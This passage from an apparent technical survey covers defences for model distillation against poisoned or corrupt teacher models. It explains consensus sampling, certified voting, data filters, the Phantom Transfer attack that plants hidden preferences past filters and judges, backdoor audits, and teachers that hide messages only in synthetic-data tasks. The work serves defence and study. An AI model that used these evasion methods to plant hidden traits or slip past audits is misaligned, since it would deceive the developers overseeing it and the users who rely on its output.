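and otherwise tries again, up to R times, before giving up. Suppose three of four teachers are safe and each would write a particular answer with probability 0.001, while D would write it with probability 0.1. The lowest three average 0.001 and all four average about 0.026, so the method accepts the answer about 4 per cent of the time. If D also gave it 0.001, the method would always accept it.

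Even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, which can lead consensus sampling to return few answers. In Narang and colleagues' medical experiment, it returned at most 2 answers out of 80 when s, the number of teachers assumed to be safe, was set to 1. With only one bad teacher and s set to 3, it returned 78, one of which was harmful. A developer who sets s to 3 is relying on at least three of the teachers being safe.

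### What the proofs guarantee

Tests support each combination rule described so far, but a cleverer attacker might do better than the attacks tested. Some methods also have a proof that they hold against any attack within stated limits.

The oldest of these is partition aggregation. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a training set into separate parts, trained one image classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. If an attacker moves k votes from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by 2k. The result is therefore certain to survive k changes to the training data if

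votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

The vote could withstand more than 500 added or removed training examples for at least half of the test images in a set of handwritten digits, but only nine in a harder set of small photographs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

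*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to models that write text. It distinguishes stability, meaning an attacker can't change the output at all, from validity, meaning an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Eight choose "Sorry", seven choose "Unfortunately", and the other five each choose a different word, none of them "Sure". Changing one vote can make "Unfortunately" win, but the model still refuses. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to change six votes, because "Sure" must overtake both refusals.

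In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 small models. In the median case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the models call a wrong tool. The combined models chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the untrained model. But running all 500 on one processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

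The guarantees are weaker for free text. With 20 models, the best method could certify that one poisoned example would leave about the first eight tokens unchanged. With nine poisoned examples, that fell to about one token. Votes on longer phrases are more split because each model words its answer slightly differently. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives an attacker complete control of a model's vote, so real attacks may do much less. When the researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the data, far more than the proof covers, voting cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

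Even so, these guarantees are of little use against a wholly corrupt teacher, because they hold only for a limited number of poisoned examples. If a developer splits the running example's 100,000 answers at random among 500 models, each model gets about 50 of D's answers, so D can influence all 500 votes. D has supplied 25,000 answers, and the proof covers fewer than 250 poisoned examples. The developer could instead train one model on each teacher's answers, so that D controls only one vote. A unanimous vote of four would then survive anything D did, though a vote of three to one might become a tie.

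Consensus sampling counts whole teachers from the start. Kalai and colleagues prove that

chance of a bad answer ≤ R × average chance among the s safest teachers

This holds for any definition of "bad", even if the remaining teachers are completely corrupt. If the three safest teachers give bad answers to an average of 0.1 per cent of prompts and R is 4, the method's expected rate of bad answers is at most 0.4 per cent. The proof does not require the safe teachers to resemble one another, but without enough overlap the method returns few answers. With three teachers, two of them safe and overlapping by 20 per cent, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9ᴿ.

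In a small test with image generators, one of three sources hid a 20-digit number in its pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of these pictures across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. The researchers call this a sanity check because the source that hid the number was deliberately simple.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that, after rejecting every candidate answer, sometimes returns one of those that came closest to acceptance instead of returning nothing. This may be better for a chatbot, but the original rule seems preferable for training data, because a developer can usually drop a prompt without losing much, provided that the dropped prompts don't all concern the same subject.

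The guarantee applies to each answer separately, but distillation uses thousands of answers. Kalai and colleagues show that each answer can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information from the corrupt teachers. If R is 3, the limit is 2 bits per answer, or 200,000 bits across 100,000 answers. The actual total may be lower, but subliminal learning works by adding up signals too small to notice in any one answer.

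Older work comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In some versions they send predictions, and the shared model learns from the combined result. *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) combines predictions using the median, because raw scores have no upper limit and one participant can therefore shift their average by any amount. When 10 of 30 participants had labelled every handwritten digit as zero, the median reduced the error rate from 65.2 to 8.3 per cent. When the 10 sent random noise as their model weights, the error rate with the median was still 81 per cent, probably because the shared model started from an average of everyone's weights. Giving less influence to participants whose scores were seldom the median reduced it to 5.4 per cent.

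Averaging probabilities is less dangerous than averaging raw scores, since no probability can exceed 1. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) proves that corrupt participants can shift each training step by at most an amount proportional to their share of the group. Under a simple attack, the shared model lost little accuracy even when 45 per cent of the participants were corrupt. Roux and colleagues also designed stronger attacks that defeated existing robust rules, including some that go beyond averaging. Their own defence also uses each participant's behaviour in earlier rounds.

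| Method | What the proof limits | What the attacker may corrupt | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | Any change to the winning answer | A limited number of training examples | The vote needs a wide margin |
| Ghitu and Wicker's extension | A chosen harmful token or phrase | A limited number of training examples | Many models must run for every answer |
| Consensus sampling | The chance of a bad answer | Up to k − s whole teachers | The method gives up if safe teachers overlap too little |
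| Averaged predictions | The shift in each training step | Whole participants, fewer than half | The proof covers classification only |

### Backdoors that the vote never meets

Kalai and colleagues note that consensus sampling should work well against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. That is true while all k models answer the user's prompt together. In distillation, the teachers answer together only on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains D's trigger, D answers much as A, B and C do, and even perfect agreement on 100,000 such prompts would reveal nothing about how D behaves when the trigger is present.

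Token-by-token rules may still remove faint traces of the backdoor from the probabilities, such as the slightly raised chance of beginning with "Sorry" in the earlier example. If only D shows that increase, taking the median removes it, while taking the arithmetic mean passes a quarter of it to a student trained on the combined probabilities.

After release, the student answers prompts without the teachers. A developer who wants a vote on users' prompts, including any that contain a trigger, has to pay to run several separately trained models for every answer.

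## Filtering the data, and what filters miss

In text distillation, the teachers' answers are saved to a file before the student trains on them, so the developer can look for bad ones and delete them. Developers usually run the filters that need the least compute first, because each filter leaves fewer answers for the next to process.

A filter's value depends on how many bad answers get past it. If a teacher supplies N answers, a fraction r of them are bad, and the filter detects a fraction d of the bad ones, then

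bad answers left = N × r × (1 − d)

A filter that detects 90 per cent of bad answers would cut D's 500 to 50. That could well defeat a backdoor attack, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The same filter would leave 500 of 5,000 bad answers, which might be enough for the attack to work.

### Format, duplicates and unusual words

The first checks are short programs that use very little compute. They reject answers with the wrong structure, stray symbols or an absurd length, and they delete copies. This removes failed generations and careless poison, such as one document pasted 250 times, but not 250 differently worded versions of it. Deleting copies needs some care when there are several teachers, because they may all give the same correct answer to a sum, and that agreement is a good sign.

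A keyword filter deletes every answer that contains a word from a list, so the developer has to know what to look for. A word-frequency test needs no list, because it compares the new data with a reference collection. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, calculated a ratio for each word w:

ratio(w) = f(w, new data) / ( f(w, reference) + 1 / size of reference )

Here f is the word's share of all the words in a collection. The last term prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. Suppose the pool and the reference each contain 10 million words, and each of D's 500 adverts names the same invented shop once. The name makes up 0.005 per cent of the pool and never occurs in the reference, so its ratio is 500, while most ordinary words have ratios around 1. The developer sets a threshold that would delete, say, 5 per cent of a clean collection, then deletes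 every answer containing a word whose ratio exceeds it.

Filtering against a reference works well for catching invented names and the odd strings that many backdoors use as triggers. It misses poisoned examples made of everyday words, and it deletes legitimate answers on any subject the reference doesn't cover.

### Calculating the answer or running the code

A program can check the results of some answers, for example by comparing a sum with the known solution or running code against tests. This finds wrong results much more reliably than a reader does, but the developer has to supply the solutions or write the tests. The developer should also run the code on an isolated machine, because a teacher's code may be malicious.

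A check for correct results can miss problems in the rest of an answer. A program that generates guessable passwords may pass all its tests, so code also needs a security scanner. A worked solution can reach the right number and still carry a hidden preference in its wording. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* studies hidden preferences in solutions to school mathematics problems after deleting the solutions with wrong final answers, so an answer check would remove nothing more from that data.

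### Judges, outliers and paraphrasing

An LLM judge can look for almost anything a developer can describe, including adverts, political slant and dangerous advice. It needs at least one model call per answer, or 100,000 for the pool in the running example. Developers who don't know what to look for can have the judge read a sample first, list suspicious themes, and then check every answer against the list. When Draganov and colleagues ran a judge of this kind on a clean dataset, it flagged 7.8 per cent of the answers. At that rate, a judge that found all 500 of D's adverts would also delete about 7,800 harmless answers. The developer can usually do without them, unless they are mostly on the subject the student most needs to learn. An injected note can also sway a judge, as described earlier.

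Outlier detection turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and deletes the answers that lie apart from the rest. A small model can produce the embeddings with little compute, and the developer needn't know what the poison is. But the method relies on poisoned answers being a minority and looking different from the others. A review summary that ends with an advert is still mostly about the product, so its embedding may lie close to those of honest summaries.

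Paraphrasing deletes nothing. Another model rewrites every answer, which should break up any pattern in the teacher's choice of words while preserving the content. It costs about as much as generating the answers a second time. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes that paraphrasing destroyed a subliminal signal in work by Schrodi and colleagues, but they paraphrased the prompts, so their result doesn't show what rewriting the answers would do. A model that preserves the content will also preserve a false claim or an advert. The paraphraser also becomes another teacher, because the student now learns from its wording, so the developer has to trust it too. (Rewording prompts during on-policy distillation, the defence in the third section, is a different technique that leaves the answers alone.)

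### Six records

The first three records below are invented examples of visible faults. The last three come from a dataset that Draganov and colleagues made with a teacher instructed to love the United Kingdom.

| Task | Answer | Check that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit | 61° | Calculation |
| Summarise a product review | A fair summary that recommends an invented shop | Word frequency or an LLM judge |
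| Write a password generator | Working code that produces guessable passwords | Security scanner |
| List three things people forget when planning a party | Ice, bin liners and extension cords | An LLM judge that knows about the attack |
| Convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit | 59° | None |
| Explain what an API is | A software intermediary | None |

The judge deleted the party list, presumably because it used the British expression "bin liners". A paraphraser changed that phrase to "trash bags". The other two answers from the pro-British teacher are correct, tidy and free of unusual words. A teacher with no preference for Britain could easily have written both, so their content gives no basis for deleting them. Students still acquired the preference from thousands of records like these.

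### How Phantom Transfer works

The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* supplies training answers but has no control over the student. Draganov and colleagues took prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions, and used Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1 as the teacher. They told the teacher to love one of four entities (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer in as few words as possible.

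They then removed every trace of the entity they could find. They used about 100 search patterns per entity to delete direct and indirect references, and the British list even included words such as "lovely" and "brilliant". GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for how favourable it was to the entity, and the researchers dropped any answer that scored above zero even once. The resulting data appeared only to teach a model to be brief.

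The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader, and counted how often it named the entity. Students of the Gemma teacher named it 51 per cent of the time on average, and students of the GPT-4.1 teacher 37 per cent. (The paper gives 51 per cent as the average across both teachers, but its detailed results average 44.) Students trained on clean versions of the data named the entity well under 1 per cent of the time.

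Most of these students belonged to a different model family from their teacher. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 84 per cent of answers after learning from Gemma. In a later test with a Gemma teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74 per cent. The effect's strength was hard to predict, since Qwen named Catholicism only 12 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its safety training prevented it from taking on that attitude.

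The method also changed how the student described itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers, Llama claimed to be conscious in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 16 per cent after clean training.

### Results of the filters

Draganov and colleagues first confirmed that their filters could stop ordinary attacks. On a standard backdoor dataset from earlier research, the word-frequency test and the judge each found every poisoned example. The word-frequency test failed completely on a dataset about Israeli dishes, which was built to change a model's behaviour more subtly, but a judge given a description of the attack found all the poisoned examples.

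The filters were then applied to the Gemma teacher's data. The detection rates in the table cover the four entities, and the last column is an average over 16 students.

| Defence | Poisoned answers detected (%) | Student names the entity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 10% of answers at random | not applicable | 55.7 |
| Word frequency, with ordinary Alpaca answers as the reference | 4.1–5.1 | 51.6 |
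| Word frequency, with a clean version of the same data as the reference | 4.3–5.4 | 52.8 |
| Judge that looks for suspicious themes | 0.1–1.2 | 53.3 |
| Judge that knows exactly how the attack works | 1.4–5.8 | 47.7 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | not applicable | 35.9 |

Every filter caught less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, and even these may have been caught mostly by chance. The researchers had set the ordinary word-frequency test to delete about 5 per cent of clean text, and the judge that looked for suspicious themes flagged fewer answers in the poisoned data than in the clean data.

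The small differences in the last column are mostly noise. Students of the Gemma teacher averaged 51 per cent without any defence and 56 per cent when answers were deleted at random, but random deletion is unlikely to have strengthened the attack. Single runs can vary a lot. In one case, OLMo's rate of naming Stalin rose from 2 to 35 per cent after random deletion.

Paraphrasing made a clearer difference, cutting the average rate by about a third compared with random deletion, but its effect varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for Reagan fell from 78 to 24 per cent, but its rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent. The average after paraphrasing was still far above the rate after clean training.

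Four ways of finding outliers among the embeddings also failed. After these filters, GPT-4.1 Mini named the entity between 30 and 82 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a classifier on poisoned answers for the same four entities, which a real developer could not do. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin, but students still named the other three entities 34 to 56 per cent of the time. The classifier left only 4,266 answers in the pro-British dataset, and a student trained on those still named the United Kingdom 36 per cent of the time.

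Two features of the experiment made filtering harder than it might be in practice. First, every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, so outlier detection had no clean majority to compare against. If D were the only biased teacher of four, its answers might stand out more. Second, GPT-5.1-mini was both the attacker's filter and the developer's judge, so the judge was screening for signs that the same model had already missed three times. A judge from another model family might detect more, although an attacker could also screen the data with several models.

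### Why reading one answer at a time isn't enough

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) showed that harmless variations between answers can carry hidden information, so a filter that judges each answer separately may flag none of them.

Filtering can work when the judge knows the code. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two of these attacks and told GPT-5 how each one encoded information. It removed all 1,035 encoded examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones. With Phantom Transfer, the judge also had a description of the attack, but it couldn't be told what to look for because nobody has identified which features of the answers carry the preference.

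People who read the data face the same difficulty. The poisoned answers looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but the team did not formally test whether human reviewers could find patterns that the judges missed.

### Share, open-ended prompts and side effects

Phantom Transfer depends on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was about as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A developer who suspects that a teacher has a hidden preference can therefore weaken its effect on the student by adding clean data from elsewhere. Adding answers from a second teacher with the same preference is less useful. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the preferred entity 22 to 44 per cent of the time after training on equal parts of Gemma's and GPT-4.1's answers, when both teachers had that preference. Souly and colleagues found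 that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, so clean data hardly weakened them.

The effect also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. A request for a story, for example, gives the teacher many more choices than a sum does. Draganov and colleagues had a model rate each prompt for open-endedness, then trained Gemma-3 on 5,000 pro-Catholic answers. The trained model named Catholicism more than 50 per cent of the time when the answers came from the most open-ended prompts, but less than 20 per cent when they came from moderately open-ended ones. Poisoned answers to the most restricted prompts also contributed, because adding them to the open-ended set strengthened the effect more than adding clean ones did.

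In one follow-up experiment, the researchers gave a teacher the preference by adding a vector to its activations instead of an instruction, and did not filter its answers. The answers openly praised the entity, yet in most cases the students named the entity or a similar one less than 20 per cent of the time. This result is hard to explain, but the amount of visible praise in a dataset is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a student will acquire the preference.

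A drop in test scores may also be a warning sign of poisoning. In the detailed results, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent on a difficult general-knowledge test after clean training on Gemma's answers, but averaged 29 per cent after poisoned training. Gemma-3's score fell from 43 to 17 per cent. The drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, so an attacker with a stronger model may be able to avoid it. A developer would also need a comparable student trained on clean data to notice the difference.

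### Auditing the students

Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, in which the student favours Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples were clean, and the other half had prompts and answers that looked innocuous. This version also survived paraphrasing and filtering by a judge that had been told how the attack worked.

They then audited students with the ordinary preference for Reagan and students with the backdoor. In one audit, they asked the student direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was or where its loyalty lay. In another, they wrote the opening words of the student's reply and let it continue, which is possible only if the model allows it. GPT-5 read the results and decided whether something seemed wrong. The table shows how often it flagged a problem, in per cent.

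| Model | Direct questions, ordinary preference | Direct questions, backdoor | Continued replies, ordinary preference | Continued replies, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 20 | not possible | not possible |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100 | 10 | not possible | not possible |
| Gemma-3 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| OLMo-2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Direct questions raised suspicion about every student with the ordinary preference but seldom revealed what was wrong. In its explanations, GPT-5 mentioned Reagan in 40 per cent of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30 per cent of those of Gemma and none for the other two students. Every comparison used Gemma-3 as the unpoisoned model, so the results for the other students have no matching control.

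The backdoored students mostly went undetected. Gemma-3 aroused suspicion, but no explanation for any student mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The researchers also used Petri, a framework in which one language model questions another at length and a third judges the conversation. Under Petri's standard instructions, the judge rated on a ten-point scale how much attention each model needed. Poisoned students, with or without a backdoor, scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the unpoisoned model scored 6.4.

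All of this evidence comes from short answers and supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training on written examples. Draganov and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning or train the students for other goals, such as better code. Longer answers would give a teacher more opportunities to express a preference, but would also give a judge more to read, so they could make detection easier or harder. Cost also prevented the researchers from repeating each condition several times.

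### Scoring data by their effect on a model

Text-based filters miss signals that only a model responds to, so several newer methods run the data through a model and measure its response.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular behaviour. In its simplest form, the score is

score(example) = ∇L(behaviour) · ∇L(example)

The first gradient describes the weight changes that would strengthen the behaviour, and the second describes the changes that training on the example would make. A high score means the two point the same way. Storing the gradients is difficult. For a student with 8 billion weights, one full gradient takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100,000 examples would need 1.6 million gigabytes. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for attribution, notes that many methods, applied naively, need unrealistic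 amounts of memory even for fine-tuning data.

Attribution can explain faults that a developer has already seen. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a tool called TURF to trace unintended behaviours to the public training data of Tülu 3, a version of Llama. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset. But attribution has to start from a visible behaviour, as it did here. If a trait is hidden, the developer might learn which answers were responsible and still see nothing wrong with them.

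Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits like flattery or cruelty. A developer could score an answer by how far it moves the activations along one of these directions. This too requires a list of traits to look for. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to audit finished models, recommends trying to elicit a trait first and using the vectors' geometry only as confirmation.

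*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports a closely related test on hidden traits. The researchers ran 512 number lists from a biased teacher and 512 from a neutral one through the original model. The difference in average activations was unrelated to the vector for the teacher's favourite animal, even when they had used that vector to create the bias. The gradients were related to that vector, clearly in Gemma and weakly in Llama. But when the bias came from a written instruction, as in Phantom Transfer, neither activations nor gradients revealed it. The researchers also knew the right vectors in advance and doubted they would have recognised the signal otherwise.

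### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data rather than from a known behaviour. Their method applies to preference data (pairs of preferred and rejected answers). A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as refusals or religious texts. The method groups related features, sorts the examples by topic and calculates, for each topic and group of features,

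score = average of (preferred − rejected) within the topic − the same average elsewhere

The bracket measures how much more the features appear in the preferred answer. Subtracting the average over the rest of the dataset removes differences found throughout it, such as preferred answers being longer. A high score predicts that training will strengthen the concept.

The researchers tested the predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, a public preference dataset. Goodfire's summary of the research, *predictive data debugging*, mentions 260,000 preference pairs. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the features changed. A version that predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58 per cent. The method also found pairs that favoured answering unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on a safety test after training.

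Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in 5 per cent of the training prompts, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They reduced these traits in several ways, though deleting individual tokens worked less well on traits that affected a whole answer. A reader could have seen all of these traits, and the researchers already had a vector for each. Draganov and colleagues call this kind of analysis a promising direction but did not try it on Phantom Transfer. Text distillation also produces single answers rather than pairs, so the developer would need a second set for comparison.

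### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Two recent methods search for hidden traits without knowing what they are. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, which assumes that the teacher had a secret instruction and looks for the instruction s that best explains its answers. The best candidate minimises

average of −log P(answer | prompt, s)

SALVE first trains a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of the instruction's words. It then has the model put those numbers into words, building the wording sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that best fit a sample of 256 examples. With the standard settings, it tries up to 768 versions. This takes nearly 200,000 example readings, about as many as two passes through the running example's pool, and doesn't require training a student.

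Given number lists from teachers instructed to love an animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven standard search methods never named it, but an older method that also puts a soft prompt into words named it in 17. SALVE also found the animal in data from which students had learned no preference. When the researchers diluted the lists with neutral ones, SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the point where students stopped acquiring the preference.

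It was much less reliable when a vector rather than an instruction had biased the teacher, and it named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. It did work on preference data from Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method, which can affect students from other model families. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs described the hidden flattery or malice well.

This makes Phantom Transfer an obvious next test, since its teachers also received their preference as an instruction. But a single recovered instruction may describe only a dataset's most noticeable feature. In Phantom Transfer, that feature is brevity, so SALVE might recover only an instruction to be concise.

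The other method, STIFLE, comes from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The developer collects several datasets on different tasks from one teacher, trains a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills should vary with the task. The method estimates the trait's direction as

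direction = S⁻¹ × average weight change

where the matrix S measures how much the weight changes vary between datasets. Suppose that four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units towards the trait, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 units towards a skill. The average change is 1 unit of trait and 5 of skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

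The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction, read what the model writes, and remove the direction if it is harmful. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, exaggerating the change made the model mention the hidden favourite animal in unrelated answers. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a harmful trait. A consistent writing style could also produce one, which would again be a problem with Phantom Transfer's short answers. Egan and colleagues argue that if the method misses a trait because it varies between datasets, the trait is less of a threat, since students would not inherit it reliably. That seems too optimistic for traits tied to one subject. If D promotes a shop only when someone asks about shopping, its datasets on other subjects will contain no sign of this, but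 the student's shopping advice will still be biased.

### Which checks work on which poison

Table entries in plain type are based on experiments, and those in italics are expectations based on how the check works. "Caught" includes methods that reveal a trait in the dataset without identifying which answers carry it.

| Check | Wrong results | Visible advert or trait | Backdoor with an unusual trigger | Hidden trait, same base model | Phantom Transfer |
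|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and duplicates | *Missed* | *Missed unless copied* | *Missed unless copied* | Missed | *Missed* |
| Keywords and word frequency | *Missed* | *Caught if the words are unusual* | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Calculation or execution | *Caught if a solution or test exists* | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* |
| LLM judge | *Reduced* | *Reduced* | Caught | Missed | Missed |
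| Outliers among embeddings | *Missed* | Untested | Untested | Untested | Missed |
| Paraphrasing | *Missed* | *Missed* | Untested | *Reduced* | Reduced |
| Feature predictions (Bhalla and colleagues) | Untested | Caught | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SALVE | Untested | Caught | Untested | Caught if the teacher had an instruction, otherwise mostly missed | Untested |
| STIFLE | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught for animal preferences | Untested |

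## Testing the student and tracing a fault to its source

Some bad answers will get past any filter, so the developer also has to test the student before release. The tests that take the least work come first: standard benchmarks of safety and ability, then a comparison of the student with its teachers and base model on the same prompts. After that, the developer can search for triggers, ask the student about its preferences, run an automated auditor on it and examine its internal activations.

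### What a clean result proves

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of the student's answers. The chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the developer needs

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a developer needs 299 answers if it appears 1 per cent of the time and 2,995 if it appears 0.1 per cent of the time. If none of n answers shows the behaviour, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 / n. These figures hold only if the answers are independent and the prompts resemble those that users will send, so asking one question 299 times tests only that question.

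For a backdoored student, p (the chance that a test answer shows the fault) depends on the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, just as a teacher's rate of bad answers depends on the prompts it receives. If no test prompt contains the trigger and the false trigger rate is zero, p is zero even if the backdoor always works when triggered, so a million clean answers are no better evidence than ten. If one test prompt in a million contains the trigger and the backdoor works 90 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 3.3 million answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

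### Comparing the student with its teachers and base model

Running the same prompts through every model helps show where a behaviour came from. If the base model already recommends the invented shop, distillation didn't cause it. If D recommends it but A, B, C and the base model never do, D is the likely source. If only the student recommends it, the cause may be the seed text, a paraphraser or a dormant backdoor in a teacher. The comparison also reveals accidental damage, such as a student that complies with more harmful requests than its base model did.

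Tests of a teacher should include some prompts from the real generation run. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with planted behaviours for testing auditing methods. Four of them hide messages in their output, but only when the task appears to be writing synthetic data. A developer who tested such a teacher only as an ordinary chatbot would probably miss this behaviour.

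### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

A student with the same backdoor as its teacher may have learned it from the training examples rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues separated these two explanations in three model families. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 0.5-billion one, a 3-billion Llama 3.2 model into a 1-billion one, and a 4-billion Gemma 3 model into a 1-billion one. The trigger was always the same odd two-letter string, and the backdoor made the model respond with a fixed refusal. In one version of the experiment the trigger appeared at a random point between words, and in the other it came at the end of the prompt.

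Each student learned from its teacher's text and probabilities on 3,000 prompts, of which 5 per cent, or 150, contained the trigger. The researchers then gave every model 120 new instructions with the trigger, with each of six other odd strings of the same length, and with nothing added. They calculated

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

Qwen teachers trained with randomly placed triggers refused 96 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 51 per cent of prompts with another string. The difference between these rates, or selectivity, was 0.45. Their students refused 16 and 19 per cent, so selectivity fell by 0.48 to −0.03. The students had essentially failed to learn the backdoor.

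A fall in selectivity can also mean that the backdoor has spread to other strings. Gemma students trained with randomly placed triggers still refused 79 per cent of prompts with the trigger, but they also refused 26 per cent of prompts with other strings, compared with 14 per cent for the teacher. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger / other strings (%) | Student refuses: trigger / other strings (%) | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Selectivity of a student trained without a teacher |
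|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96 / 51 | 16 / 19 | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 100 / 99 | 95 / 44 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 100 / 38 | 47 / 28 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 100 / 71 | 97 / 6 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 100 / 14 | 79 / 26 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 100 / 13 | 97 / 17 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The last column describes students trained on the same prompts, but with human-written answers instead of a teacher's output, plus the fixed refusal for the 150 prompts with the trigger. When the trigger came at the end, these Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students. The distilled Llama students all reached a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, so the data rather than the teacher evidently determined which strings the students responded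 to.

Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger at the end always has the same position and context, so all 150 examples teach the same pattern. A randomly placed trigger appears in 150 different contexts, and students needed the teacher's help to learn it.

The small Qwen student needed a teacher to learn the backdoor even when the trigger came at the end. It refused about 10 per cent of triggered prompts without a teacher, and 62 per cent when trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities. The 150 poisoned examples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the 2,850 clean answers. A teacher's harmless answers can therefore help a student learn a backdoor that somebody else put in the data. This may be because model-written text is easier for a student to fit than human writing, which leaves more capacity for learning the poison.

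The trigger's position in the training data also determined where the student's backdoor worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of prompts also refused 44 to 89 per cent of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of those prompts, but 85 to 88 per cent when the trigger came at the end. A tester who put the trigger in the middle because that worked on the teacher could wrongly conclude that the student was nearly clean. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that position made little difference in other backdoored models and that alternative trigger words also worked, so a tester can't assume that position will or won't matter.

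Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts for Qwen, with the trigger at the end. The refusal rate was 7 per cent with 60 triggered prompts, 95 per cent with 150 and 98 per cent with 300. The total number of prompts stayed at 3,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of triggered prompts from that of their share. With no triggered prompts, no student in any family learned to single out the trigger.

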